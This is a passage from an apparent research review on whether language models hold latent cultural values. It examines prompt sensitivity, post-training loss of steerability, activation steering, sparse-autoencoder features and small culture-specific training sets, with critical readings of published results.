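This helps explain why translating questions into English improved some models' answers in the MSQA benchmark. For a rare language, a model's better understanding of English can outweigh whatever the local language would have made accessible. The researchers also excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, and none of the 13 languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa. A model's command of Igbo might be too weak for the local language's advantage to appear.

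The questions tested knowledge, and language seems to be a much weaker cue for values. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, translating the survey question without naming a country moved the answers of three of the four models slightly away from those of people who speak the language. This is consistent with models adapting to a culture when someone names it but not when they have to infer it. Not adapting may also be reasonable, since a person who writes in Spanish could be from Mexico or Spain.

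### Answers that change with the wording

In prompting studies, an effect of the prompt's format can also look like a value. Kabir and colleagues found that reversing the answer options halved the number of questions on which GPT-4o matched Bangladeshi opinion. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues tested for a related effect in their fourth condition by changing the order of the four facts. The models picked the option whose fact came first 28% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same culture in all four orders for 69% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 Nano did so for only 36%. Random choices would agree across all four orders less than 2% of the time, so the models had preferences, but the order of the facts could often override them.

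The phrasing of a request can matter more than naming a country in it. For GPT-5.4, adding "I am from" and a country to the translated question improved the match by 0.012. Changing that sentence to a request for a prediction improved it by a further 0.066. Rephrasing also had the larger effect for Gemini and Qwen. Testing only the "I am from" prompt would have suggested that GPT-5.4 contained almost no information about these countries.

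Gemini's high score covers only the 79% of prediction questions to which it gave usable answers. Many of its refusals were in Arabic.

Not every change to a prompt affects the results. Choenni and Shutova shuffled their five examples and found that the same 73% of imperfect questions improved. Researchers can average out much of the instability by repeating each question with different orders and phrasings. But a difference of a few points between two cultures, measured with one prompt, is poor evidence of what a model has learned about either.

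### How post-training can block a prompt

Even a well-designed prompt may fail because post-training has made a model less able to respond to it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately produced this kind of damage to study it.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. A question about individualism, for example, might ask whether to assess students on their own work or their group's. For each dimension, they trained two copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one to give the answer at one end and one to give the answer at the other. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, out of training to test the models.

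They measured three things:

- *Default*: how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt did not mention a side.
- *Steerability*: how often it chose the right answer for each side when told to follow that side.
- *Recognition*: how often it could say which answer expressed each side.

A question counted towards steerability or recognition only if the model got both sides right. A model that always gives the same answer would score zero on both measures.

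After the one-sided training, the researchers trained the damaged Llama models again, this time solely to recognise which answer expressed which side. The table shows the models' average results on questions they had not been trained on.

| | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
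| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After one-sided training, the model lost almost all of its ability to choose the other side's answer on request. The loss was just as large for questions about work and family, which were not in the training data. When the model failed to choose the requested answer, it usually failed to recognize it too, so it rarely identified the right answer without giving it.

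Recognition training restored both recognition and steerability, including on work and family questions, and mostly left the default in place. Anyone who tested only the damaged model might therefore have wrongly concluded that it didn't know what collectivism was. The researchers caution that the recovery does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt are worded similarly, so practice with one may have helped with the other.

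The model's written answers are further evidence that the values had survived. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully follows the instruction, the original model scored 6.28 when asked to argue for a given side. After one-sided training, it still scored 5.12 when asked to argue for the side it had been trained against, even though it almost never chose that side's answer in the multiple-choice test. It could still express that view but had learned to pick one kind of option whatever the question.

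Reward training had similar effects, even when the raters disagreed. Dierking and colleagues simulated groups of raters in which a quarter preferred the opposite answer. Under the strongest training pressure, the models chose the majority's side by default 93% of the time, about as often as when the raters were unanimous. With a 55 to 45 split, they did so 70% of the time. If a quarter of an assistant's raters preferred the Igbo way of sharing a harvest, the assistant might still recommend equal portions to nearly everyone.

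A smaller experiment with American survey questions shows that even an undamaged model can fail to recognise positions that it can learn quickly. The researchers chose political questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans. Before the researchers trained it, Llama matched both groups to their positions on only 13% of the test questions. They then trained it towards one group, and afterwards to recognise both groups' positions on other questions, which raised the figure to 64%. American politics fills a large part of the internet, so a lack of text is very unlikely to have caused the original failure. The training may have taught the model how to do the task, or helped it apply a familiar left–right pattern to new questions.

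It is uncertain how much of this happens in real assistants. Dierking and colleagues trained their models on a couple of hundred questions that all favour individualism, whereas developers train assistants on many goals at once, and the researchers say their setup is not meant to represent deployed models. They cite *Spectrum Tuning* (2026), which found that released assistants were less steerable than their pretrained versions across a broad range of tasks. However, even after post-training, the assistants in *The Culture Within* could still usually follow a local norm when the prompt stated it explicitly.

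The experiment also doesn't test whether a model has learned a rare culture's values. Its prompts described each side in plain words, and individualism and collectivism are familiar ideas in English. If a model never learned how Igbo families rank their obligations, recognition training on Hofstede's dimensions would not teach it that ranking.

### What a failed prompt proves

A failed prompt is evidence that a model lacks a value, but usually weak evidence. Suppose that a model is equally likely to have learned a people's priorities or not. A model without them would fail a certain test 95% of the time. A model with them would fail 60% of the time, because the name is a poor cue, the format is confusing or post-training gets in the way. After one failure, the probability that the model has the priorities is

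(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%.

The failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 39%. If a model with the priorities would fail 10% of the time, the same result would lower the probability to about 10%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how reliably the prompt works when the value is present. Researchers can estimate this by testing the same prompt on cultures the model certainly knows. Britain, Canada and the United States are well documented, yet Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its plain English answers.

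In the first case, a success would raise the probability to 89%, but only because a model without the priorities would rarely pass this imaginary test. If the test had four options, as in DiSCo, such a model would pass a quarter of the time by guessing, and one correct answer would raise the probability to only about 62%.

To find out whether an assistant lacks Igbo priorities or just can't use them, a researcher could start with an open model whose pretrained and assistant versions are both available. Each version would see pairs of settlements to family disputes and choose the one an Igbo elder would prefer. If the pretrained version did well and the assistant did badly, post-training would be the likely cause. If both did badly, the researcher could train a copy of the model to recognise Igbo settlements in land disputes, then test it on disputes over school fees and inheritance. A second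 copy, trained on a neighbouring people's settlements, would show how much of any improvement came from learning the task or from values the two peoples share. If the Igbo-trained copy did no better than the second copy on the new Igbo disputes, the most likely explanation would be that the model had never learned what is distinctive about the Igbo.

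## What steering a model's internal activations recovers

A prompt may fail to draw out cultural values that a model has learned, so researchers also use activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations directly. If adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompt doesn't change a model's answers, but steering makes them recognisably Nigerian, the model had probably learned more about Nigerian values than its earlier answers showed.

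### How steering works

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents the text as lists of numbers, its *activations*. To steer a model towards a country, researchers typically follow four steps:

1. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same question with and without "I live in Turkey".
2. They run the model on every prompt and record its activations at a chosen layer, often at the last word.
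3. They average the activations for each half of the pairs and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the *steering vector*.
4. They add a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer while the model answers new questions.

In symbols,

v = mean(h with the sentence) − mean(h without it), and h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's activations, h′ is the steered version and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way.

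Because the vector contains no sentences and the model's weights stay the same, a steered model that names a Turkish city must have learned the name in training. But the pairs used to build the vector can also add information. "I live in Turkey" adds nothing about Turkish life, whereas pairs that contrast an Igbo elder's rulings with an American mediator's would put some Igbo priorities into the vector. Researchers also add information if they choose the steering strength, α, by checking which value brings the answers closest to a known target.

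A steered model can score better for reasons unrelated to what the answers mean. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then rearranged which letter had which meaning. In all five rearrangements, the vectors' effect followed the original letters more than the meanings, but on a second dataset, of moral judgements, it followed the meanings more. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying which answer gets which letter, as the main multiple-choice studies below did.

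### When the local language is too weak a cue

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan, which is right for most Japanese pumpkins. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce two ways of getting a local answer: *implicit localization*, where the language of the question is the only cue, and *explicit localization*, where the prompt names the country.

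They tested seven models on Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali questions, each with one American and one local option. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy in English with the country named and its accuracy in the local language without the country named. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher in English with the country named, and the gap reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya-8b, a multilingual model. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, compared with 35 for the 9-billion version, and 20 points for the 70-billion Llama 3.1, compared with 37 for the 8-billion version.

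The gap partly reflects how well a model understands each language, because the two conditions differ in language as well as the cue. But poor Bengali can't easily explain Aya's 68-point gap, which means it answered at most 32% of the Bengali questions correctly, when guessing between two options would have scored 50%. Unless Aya often failed to give a valid answer, it was favouring the American option. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap across the models.

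To find where this happens inside Gemma 2 9B, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran a question in Russian with options labelled A and B, then copied the activations at the last position into a run of the English version, whose options were labelled 1 and 2. Because the labels differed, a switch from "1" (George) to "2" (Sergey) meant that the copied activations had transferred the culture and not just the answer. The switch happened mostly between layers 23 and 30 of the model's 42, whether the cue was the language or the country's name, though the language had a weaker effect.

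They then made steering vectors from prompts with and without the country's name. The table shows how often the steered model chose the local answer.

| Task | Language only | Vector from all tasks | Vector from the names task | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely city | 43% | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Likely personal name | 61% | 74% | 75% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by a model | 56% | 61% | 64% | 79% |
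| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 77% | 77% | 86% |

A vector made only from questions about personal names also helped with cities, so it seems to represent something more general than names. Steering closed about two-thirds of the gap for cities but less than a fifth for CulturalBench, whose questions are broader. It never matched a prompt that named the country, so on these questions it revealed no knowledge beyond what the prompt did.

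The researchers averaged the vectors for other cultures and applied this "universal" vector to a language they had left out. For Bengali, it raised the share of local answers from 62% to 68%, compared with 78% for Bengali's own vector and 88% for naming Bangladesh in the prompt. This is better evidence of latent knowledge than the other results because none of the prompts behind the universal vector mentioned Bangladesh, so that link must have come from the model.

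The vector might instead steer the model away from the American answer, which would be enough to succeed when the only alternative is the local one. Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar improvement when each option came from a different culture, but they describe the evidence for a universal vector as preliminary. The same experiment would be easy to try in Igbo because it needs no pairs about Igbo life.

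### Steering with a language instead of a country

If a model ties a culture closely to its language, a vector for the language might also bring out the culture. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each language from up to 1,000 translated sentences. They subtracted the average activations for all other languages from the average for the target language. They then added these vectors to the activations of several models, including Qwen2.5-72B, as the models answered questions about everyday life in different regions.

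The largest improvement for any region was 1.5 percentage points. The average was below half a point, and some regions did worse. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect, so the language vectors changed the answers but did not reliably improve them. The multiple-choice questions left little room for improvement, since the system already answered about 87% of them correctly when the prompt named the region.

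Veselovsky and colleagues also found that a vector from contrasting a Russian prompt with its English translation was less effective than one from contrasting prompts with and without the country's name. Both results suggest that models represent a culture partly separately from its language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) supports this, reporting that across four models, an average of 57% of the neurons specific to a culture were not specific to its language.

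Developers often train multilingual models to represent other languages more like English, so that a fact learned in English is available in Greek. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four such methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four improved its answers to general questions but worsened its answers to questions that depend on the country, such as which emergency number to call. One method raised general accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered local accuracy by 3.4. Steering worked best in middle layers for general facts and in deeper layers for local answers, so steering each separately recovered part of the loss. Some local knowledge that seems missing may therefore have been easier to reach before this training.

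### What researchers can read without steering

Researchers can also look for cultural knowledge by reading activations instead of changing them. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 models on figures from ten mythologies, such as each tradition's supreme sky god. A simple classifier that read the models' activations identified the right mythology for 79% of the figures. The models picked the right figure from ten options 67% of the time, but named it unaided only 26% of the time.

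The researchers conclude that the models represent these cultures but fail when they have to produce an answer. The first two tests are easier, though, because both give the model the figure's name. A model could recognise "Ukko" as Finnish without being able to recall Ukko when asked for the Finnish sky god. Spelling alone was enough to identify 60% of the mythologies, so the activations added 19 points. Still, Gemma 4 31B chose the right figure 95% of the time but produced it only 43% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had stored many names that it could not recall on request.

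A rare culture may also become distinct only in a model's later layers. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) trained a second model to describe the first model's activations in words, layer by layer. When the first model answered a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions mentioned Japan in the middle layers and Korea only later. For less-represented cultures, the right culture tended to appear later, and a neighbouring or default culture more often appeared first. A question about the Igbo might similarly activate a general idea of Nigeria but never a specifically Igbo one.

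### Cultural features and rarer details

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models give poor local answers because they lack the knowledge or because they fail to express it. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For example, Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, while the features most distinctive of Russia largely concerned sanctions and international relations.

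The researchers collected about 200 statements for each of 22 countries, half from web text and half written by GPT-4.1. They found which features best predicted the country. For each country, they averaged the activity of these features and subtracted the average for the other 21 countries. Adding the result to the model's activations strengthened the features typical of that country.

They tested the method with open-ended requests, such as a short story about a boy and his kite. When the request named no country, 33% of Gemma 2 9B's responses most resembled the United States and 27% the United Kingdom, a default much like the one in *DiSCo*. Two other language models then compared steered responses with responses to a prompt that included "I am from" and the country's name. Disagreements between these two models counted as ties.

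| Gemma 2 9B, compared with naming the country | Steering won | Tied | Naming won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the culture | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Rarity of the cultural details | 53% | 30% | 17% |

Combining steering with the country's name did better still, winning 55% of the comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. Khanuja and colleagues infer that models don't necessarily lack rare cultural knowledge. The design of the vector partly supports this, because strengthening a feature, which is a pattern the model has already learned, cannot add a new concept. But the researchers use the 200 statements to identify which features belong to which country, so the method can supply a missing link between a country and things the model already represents.

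Two choices favored steering in the comparison. For each country, the researchers picked the lowest steering strength that scored higher than the prompt while keeping the text fluent. The prompt "I am from Thailand" is also a weak request for Thai content, and asking for a story set in Thailand would have been a harder test.

The results also varied by country. Steering beat the prompt on faithfulness in 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The researchers suggest that the Egyptian vector contained relevant information but did not identify the country clearly enough on its own.

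The researchers drew their web statements from a collection covering more than 240 countries and regions and kept only countries with at least 500 statements, which excluded the least documented cultures from the experiment. Thailand met this threshold, so it is not one of those cultures, even though the model seldom produced Thai details by default. Egypt is the only African country among the 22.

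### Steering values along two axes

None of these experiments directly tests what people think is right. Trung Duc Anh Dang, Tung Kieu and Sarah Masud came closer in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They turned the ten questions behind the World Values Survey's cultural map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. A question about the importance of religion, for example, became a decision about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

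They built the vectors from half the dilemmas and tested them on the other half. Each pair consisted of the same dilemma followed by opposite choices, such as one secular and one traditional. The pairs mentioned no country, so the vectors could represent the difference between the two kinds of choice but not which kind Indians prefer.

The three models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The table gives each model's average distance from the four countries on the map, so lower is better.

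| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Country named | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Survey profile in the prompt | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Survey profile and steering | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Naming the country hardly helped, although it worked very well for names and cities in the study by Veselovsky and colleagues. The models here are smaller, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a model can evidently identify a country's cities without using that country's values to resolve a dilemma.

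Steering moved Qwen most of the way to all four countries' positions on the map, and Llama only about a quarter of the way. This shows that the researchers could control the models' choices, but it is poor evidence that the models contained information about the countries' values. The survey profile gave each country's typical answers to the same ten questions that determine its position. Specifying those answers takes about 22 bits, and the researchers then chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the country's known position. The result therefore fits the view that a model has the concepts but needs the weight of each concept to be supplied.

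Some of the supplied information also looks wrong. The profile for Denmark describes a person as "Not very happy" and the one for Mexico as "Not at all happy", although people in both countries usually report high happiness in surveys. The researchers may have read the happiness scale backwards.

The dilemmas also do not measure quite the same thing as the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten topics. A fairer target would be the choices people in each country make when given the same dilemmas.

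A vector's effect also depended on the situation. Pushing Qwen along the axis from survival to self-expression moved it towards self-expression in dilemmas about work but towards survival in dilemmas about the law, and the two shifts almost cancelled out in the average. The effect could be different in a dilemma about a family dispute over a harvest.

Xu and colleagues steered four models towards their twelve Chinese Social Values, using dilemmas based on news reports from *People's Daily*. Vectors made from Chinese text also worked in five other languages. The average score rose by 5.9 points, usually from a high starting level, and the largest gain was 20 points, for a model that had scored 64 in Chinese. But in each dilemma, the alternative to the Chinese value put short-term or personal gain first, so a vector for general unselfishness could have produced much of the improvement without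 representing anything specific to China.

### Reaching an unusual combination of values

Dang, Kieu and Masud also measured how far steering along one axis moves a model along the other, which they call *entanglement*:

E = unintended movement / intended movement.

An E of 0 would mean that the axes were independent. The averages were 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen.

The axes are also related among people. More secular countries tend to put more weight on self-expression, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries. Entanglement could therefore help when a developer knows a country's position on only one axis, by moving the model in a plausible direction on the other. But one axis accounts for only about 22% of the variation between countries on the other, so there could be many exceptions.

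Suppose a community is devout and respects authority, but is also trusting and politically active. The first two traits put it at the traditional end of one axis, and the other two put it at the self-expression end of the other. To match it, a developer has to push the model in opposite directions on the two axes. If the two pushes add up, moving the model one unit in the same direction on both axes takes 1 / (1 + E) units of steering on each, while moving it one unit in opposite directions takes 1 / (1 − E). With Gemma's E of 0.77, moving in the same direction takes 0.56 units and moving in opposite directions takes 4.35, nearly eight times as much.

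Such strong steering may not be possible. Increasing α had little further effect once it reached about 0.5 or 0.6, and stronger steering made the models' text less fluent. Entanglement therefore makes unusual combinations of values harder to reach, even if the model represents each value well.

Adding steering to the survey profile made Gemma's match to Denmark worse: its distance from Denmark rose from 1.19 to 1.63. Steering brought the model closer on the traditional–secular axis but pushed it further away on the other.

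Prompting can partly separate the axes. With the survey profile in the prompt, Llama's E fell from 0.72 to 0.53, which would reduce the extra difficulty of an unusual combination from about six times to about three. Gemma and Qwen improved much less.

### Which cultures and values the experiments covered

| Study | What it tested | Cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mostly facts: names, cities and customs | Turkish, Russian, French, Bengali and American |
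| Al Ghussin and colleagues | Facts about everyday life | Many regions, including Azerbaijan |
| Khanuja and colleagues | Cultural details in stories and other writing | 22 well-documented countries |
| Xu and colleagues | Values | Chinese |
| *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* | Values | Danish, Indian, Mexican and Vietnamese |

The best evidence that steering brings out stored information is therefore about facts. The experiments on values used national cultures with large written records. Bengali, the language with the largest gap between the two kinds of localization, has more than 200 million speakers and a long literary tradition.

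Steering may also work less well in languages with little training data, for reasons unrelated to values. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tried to make text in 11 languages more positive or negative. Vectors made from English could overwhelm a model's weaker representations of low-resource languages and make its output collapse. Vectors made from word lists in many languages avoided this and worked better for most of the languages with less data. If a developer steered an Igbo conversation with a vector made from English prompts and got nonsense, that would be weak evidence about whether the model had learned Igbo values.

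## What small culture-specific training sets add

A few hundred or a few thousand examples from one culture can noticeably raise a model's scores on questions about that culture. Researchers usually attribute such a gain to selection, meaning that the examples draw out information already in the model. The examples cover only a small part of the culture, so if the model also improves on questions outside that part, it presumably learned those answers during pretraining. Zhou and colleagues reasoned this way about the thousand examples in LIMA.

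The same gain could also come from the model learning the values from the new training set rather than recovering them from pretraining, especially when researchers draw the training and test questions from the same pool. Or the model may only have learned a style that graders like.

Training can change a model's stated values even when the text has little to do with them. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained a small multilingual model on just 2,000 sentences at a time, then gave it 237 fill-in-the-gap questions from the World Values Survey in 13 languages. News and Wikipedia text changed 7% to 35% of its answers, depending on the language of the questions, and the Bible and the Quran changed 9% to 43%. Mostly the same answers changed whatever the training language. The researchers suggest that the meaning of the training text may not be the main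 cause. So culture-specific training has worked only if the model's answers move towards the right culture, and further than unrelated text would have moved them.

### Teaching models what native speakers prefer

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of a small training set. Its dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, such as whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. People and nine language models wrote 31,700 responses, and native speakers rated each from 1 to 10 for cultural fit.

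The researchers set aside 150 questions per culture as a test. They used the remaining questions to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to prefer the highest-rated response to each question over the lowest-rated one. The training sets had only 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to the test questions against human-written ones, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

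| Average score before and after training | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models with stronger initial cultural performance benefit more. Llama started well behind Qwen and Gemma in all three languages and gained the most in each. Across the twelve combinations of model and language, the correlation between starting score and gain is about 0.1. In Chinese, where Qwen had less room to improve, Llama also closed a larger share of its distance from a perfect 10 (18%, compared with 12% for Qwen).

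Mistral fits the claim, since it started low and hardly improved. But in Chinese it started only a quarter of a point below Llama, which gained about fourteen times as much.

The claim has more support within Mistral's results. Its scores on Chinese proverbs and slang, and on specific things such as dishes and places, were very low and fell further with training. Its scores on social norms and everyday common sense started higher and rose by about 0.6 each. Guo and colleagues infer that preference training only works if a model has some basic knowledge of the culture. That is reasonable, but a model can have a low starting score, such as 3.5, either because it knows little about China or because it knows a fair amount and answers badly. Mistral may have lacked the knowledge, while Llama may have had it but answered badly.

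Some other results suggest that Llama's gains came mostly from selection. Guo and colleagues trained it on equal-sized sets of response pairs about its target culture, foreign cultures, or a mixture of the two. It did best on Chinese and Arab questions after training on the mixture. If the examples had worked by supplying facts about China, replacing half of them with examples about other countries should have made Llama worse on Chinese questions.

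The researchers also tried a method that takes its preferences from the model itself instead of from native speakers' ratings. For Llama, this worked about as well as the human ratings, with an average gain of 0.81 across the three languages compared with 0.72. (For Gemma and Qwen, the human ratings worked better.)

Style probably accounts for some of the improvement. Guo and colleagues compared their data with about 2,000 translated response pairs per language from a general dataset that favors truthful and helpful answers and isn't about any culture. The general data produced about three-quarters of the cultural data's average gain in Arabic, but only about a sixth in Chinese. The Chinese results are therefore better evidence that the cultural examples contributed something that ordinary practice at answering questions could not.

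The researchers also trained the models to reproduce the human-written answers directly. This should have helped if the models simply lacked facts, but it left Llama's Chinese score almost unchanged, at 3.81, and lowered Qwen's from 7.29 to 5.40. Qwen probably learned to write answers that GPT-4o scored lower, since training on correct answers about China is unlikely to have made it forget so much about the country. If a change in writing can lower a model's score by almost two points, it could also explain a gain of one point.

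Training on even a quarter of the Chinese data, fewer than 400 questions, improved the models. Guo and colleagues report that this amount "can lead to a 74% improvement". The largest improvement in the table above is 29%, so the 74% presumably comes from one of the smaller models they tested separately, which benefited most from small amounts of data. The trained models also did better on most questions from two other cultural benchmarks, one of which is multiple choice, so writing style matters less there.

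These results provide little evidence about contested values or poorly documented cultures. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out sensitive topics, and their "opinion" category covers matters such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture are among the best documented outside the West.

### Training a model on its own answers

A researcher can rule out most forms of supply by letting the model write the training set. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 8B, using a method they call CultureSPA:

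1. The model wrote about 13,000 multiple-choice questions, modelled on 260 from the World Values Survey.
2. It answered each question once with no country in the prompt, and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. The researchers kept the answers that changed when the prompt named a country. There were 62,127 of these, or about 27% of the total.
4. They trained the model to give those answers when a prompt named the country.

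They then tested the model on the 260 real survey questions. A score of 100 would mean that it always gave the country's most common answer. The average score across the 18 countries was 62.29 when the prompt named no country, 66.22 when it named one, and 68.01 after training.

This is some of the clearest evidence for latent values. Nobody from Nigeria or Thailand contributed an answer to the training set, and the researchers used the survey's answers only for scoring, so whatever brought the model closer to Nigerians was already in it. The gain also didn't come from practice with questions very similar to those in the test. When the model worked from only one real question per topic, the basic version of the method scored 67.28 instead of 67.29.

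To check whether any training on survey-style questions would have helped, the researchers trained another copy on an equal number of answers that had not changed when the prompt named a country. That copy's answers moved closer to those of a few Western countries, such as Canada and Britain, and further from those of countries in Asia and Africa. So the useful training answers were the ones that depended on the country.

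The gain from training is small, though, and a better prompt achieves most of it. The score of 68.01 comes from a variant in which the model was also told to consider how the country's culture relates to others when writing its training answers. Giving the original model the same instruction during the test, without any training, raised its score to 67.50.

| Prompt used in the test | Average, before → after training | Nigeria, before → after training |
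|---|---|---|
| Names the country | 66.22 → 68.01 | 60.46 → 65.42 |
| Also asks the model to compare cultures | 67.50 → 67.65 | 62.96 → 66.92 |

Prompts alone thus account for 5.2 of the 5.7 points between the lowest score and the highest. This is expected, because a prompt had already elicited the training answers from the model. Training on them can make the model give such answers more reliably, but it gives the model no new information about the country.

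Nigeria is an exception, gaining four points even under the better prompt. Zimbabwe gained two, while Kenya gained less than half a point and Ethiopia lost almost one, so Nigeria's result may be partly due to chance. A Mistral model gained more than Llama, rising from 61.7 to 65.8 when the prompt named the country.

The cultural information in the model may also have been rather coarse. In the survey, the 18 countries fall into two groups. One contains the countries of North America and Western Europe, along with Australia and New Zealand, and the other contains the rest, including Nigeria, China and Bolivia. Xu and colleagues compared how similar each pair of countries was in the survey with how similar it was in the model's answers. The correlation was already 0.87 with a prompt and rose to 0.92 after training. A model could achieve much of that correlation by distinguishing Western countries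 from the rest, without capturing how Nigerians differ from Bolivians, let alone how the Igbo differ from their neighbours.

### Adding local text

Developers can also continue a model's pretraining on text in one language before they turn it into an assistant. This is supply on a much larger scale, and it usually has a larger effect. Guo and colleagues tested versions of three of their models that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text and Japanese instructions:

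| Score on Japanese questions | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.63 | 5.09 | 2.34 |
| Preference training only | 3.11 | 5.28 | 2.35 |
| Japanese text only | 5.69 | 6.51 | 3.41 |
| Japanese text, then preference training | 6.01 | 6.61 | 3.81 |

The Japanese text added between 1.1 and 3.1 points, and preference training then added another 0.1 to 0.4. (Guo and colleagues give the second range as 0.2 to 0.4, but Gemma gained 0.1.) Preference training did not help Mistral at first but did after the model was trained on more Japanese text, as one would expect if preference training had previously had little to select from.

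Not all of the larger gain came from new knowledge about Japan. The researchers asked the questions in Japanese, so a model that had become better at Japanese could also make more use of what it had learned in English. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.82 without extra Japanese training, slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored with it. As Gu and colleagues' account would predict, the larger model may already have learned what the smaller one learned only from the extra text.

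A Danish study separates fluency from cultural knowledge more clearly. In *DAKULTUR*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) asked 63 people, mostly recruited through Danish universities, to write questions that require an understanding of Danish culture. Participants then accepted or rejected answers from three models, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two were trained to follow instructions using machine-translated Danish examples, and participants accepted 14% and 15% of their answers. The third was first trained on ordinary Danish text, and participants accepted 42% of its answers.

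The improvement came from continued pretraining, although people sometimes cite this result as a success for small sets of native examples. Participants rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never because of bad Danish, so the translated examples had made the models fluent without teaching them much about Denmark.

The Danish text helped more with norms and everyday life than with trivia, geography and politics. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add values to a model, since people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. Guo and colleagues found that their Chinese annotators could immediately answer 96% of the questions about social norms and all the questions about everyday common sense. But when they searched Google for the answers, the best of the top ten pages scored below 3 out of 10 on average. If Danes are similar, Müller-Eberstein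 and colleagues' model must have picked up many norms from text that never states them, such as stories and conversations in which people follow them.

However, the participants mostly asked for information and avoided politically and morally charged subjects. Llama 2 is also an old model trained on little Danish text. A current model would start from a much higher level, so the same text might add less.

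### When there is not enough local text

Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic have tens of millions of speakers but relatively little written text, because those speakers usually write in standard Arabic. *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025) made up the shortfall with text from a larger model, Cohere's Command R+. The model translated 5.5 million English educational texts into each dialect and wrote stories, essays and conversations based on local news, proverbs and descriptions of local people. The researchers added web pages about local food, festivals, music and other traditions, then mixed all this with existing text in several languages. They continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 98.6 billion words.

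On questions about local culture, the finished model scored 5.72 out of 10 for Egypt and 5.86 for Morocco, while Qwen's own assistant of the same size scored 2.86 and 2.31. The small model had evidently lacked much of this knowledge, or been unable to express it in dialect. But Gemma 3 4B, a general model of similar size, scored 7.61 for Egypt and 5.42 for Morocco without any of this training, so it apparently already had what the small model lacked. The judge was another Gemma model, which may have favoured Gemma 3 4B.

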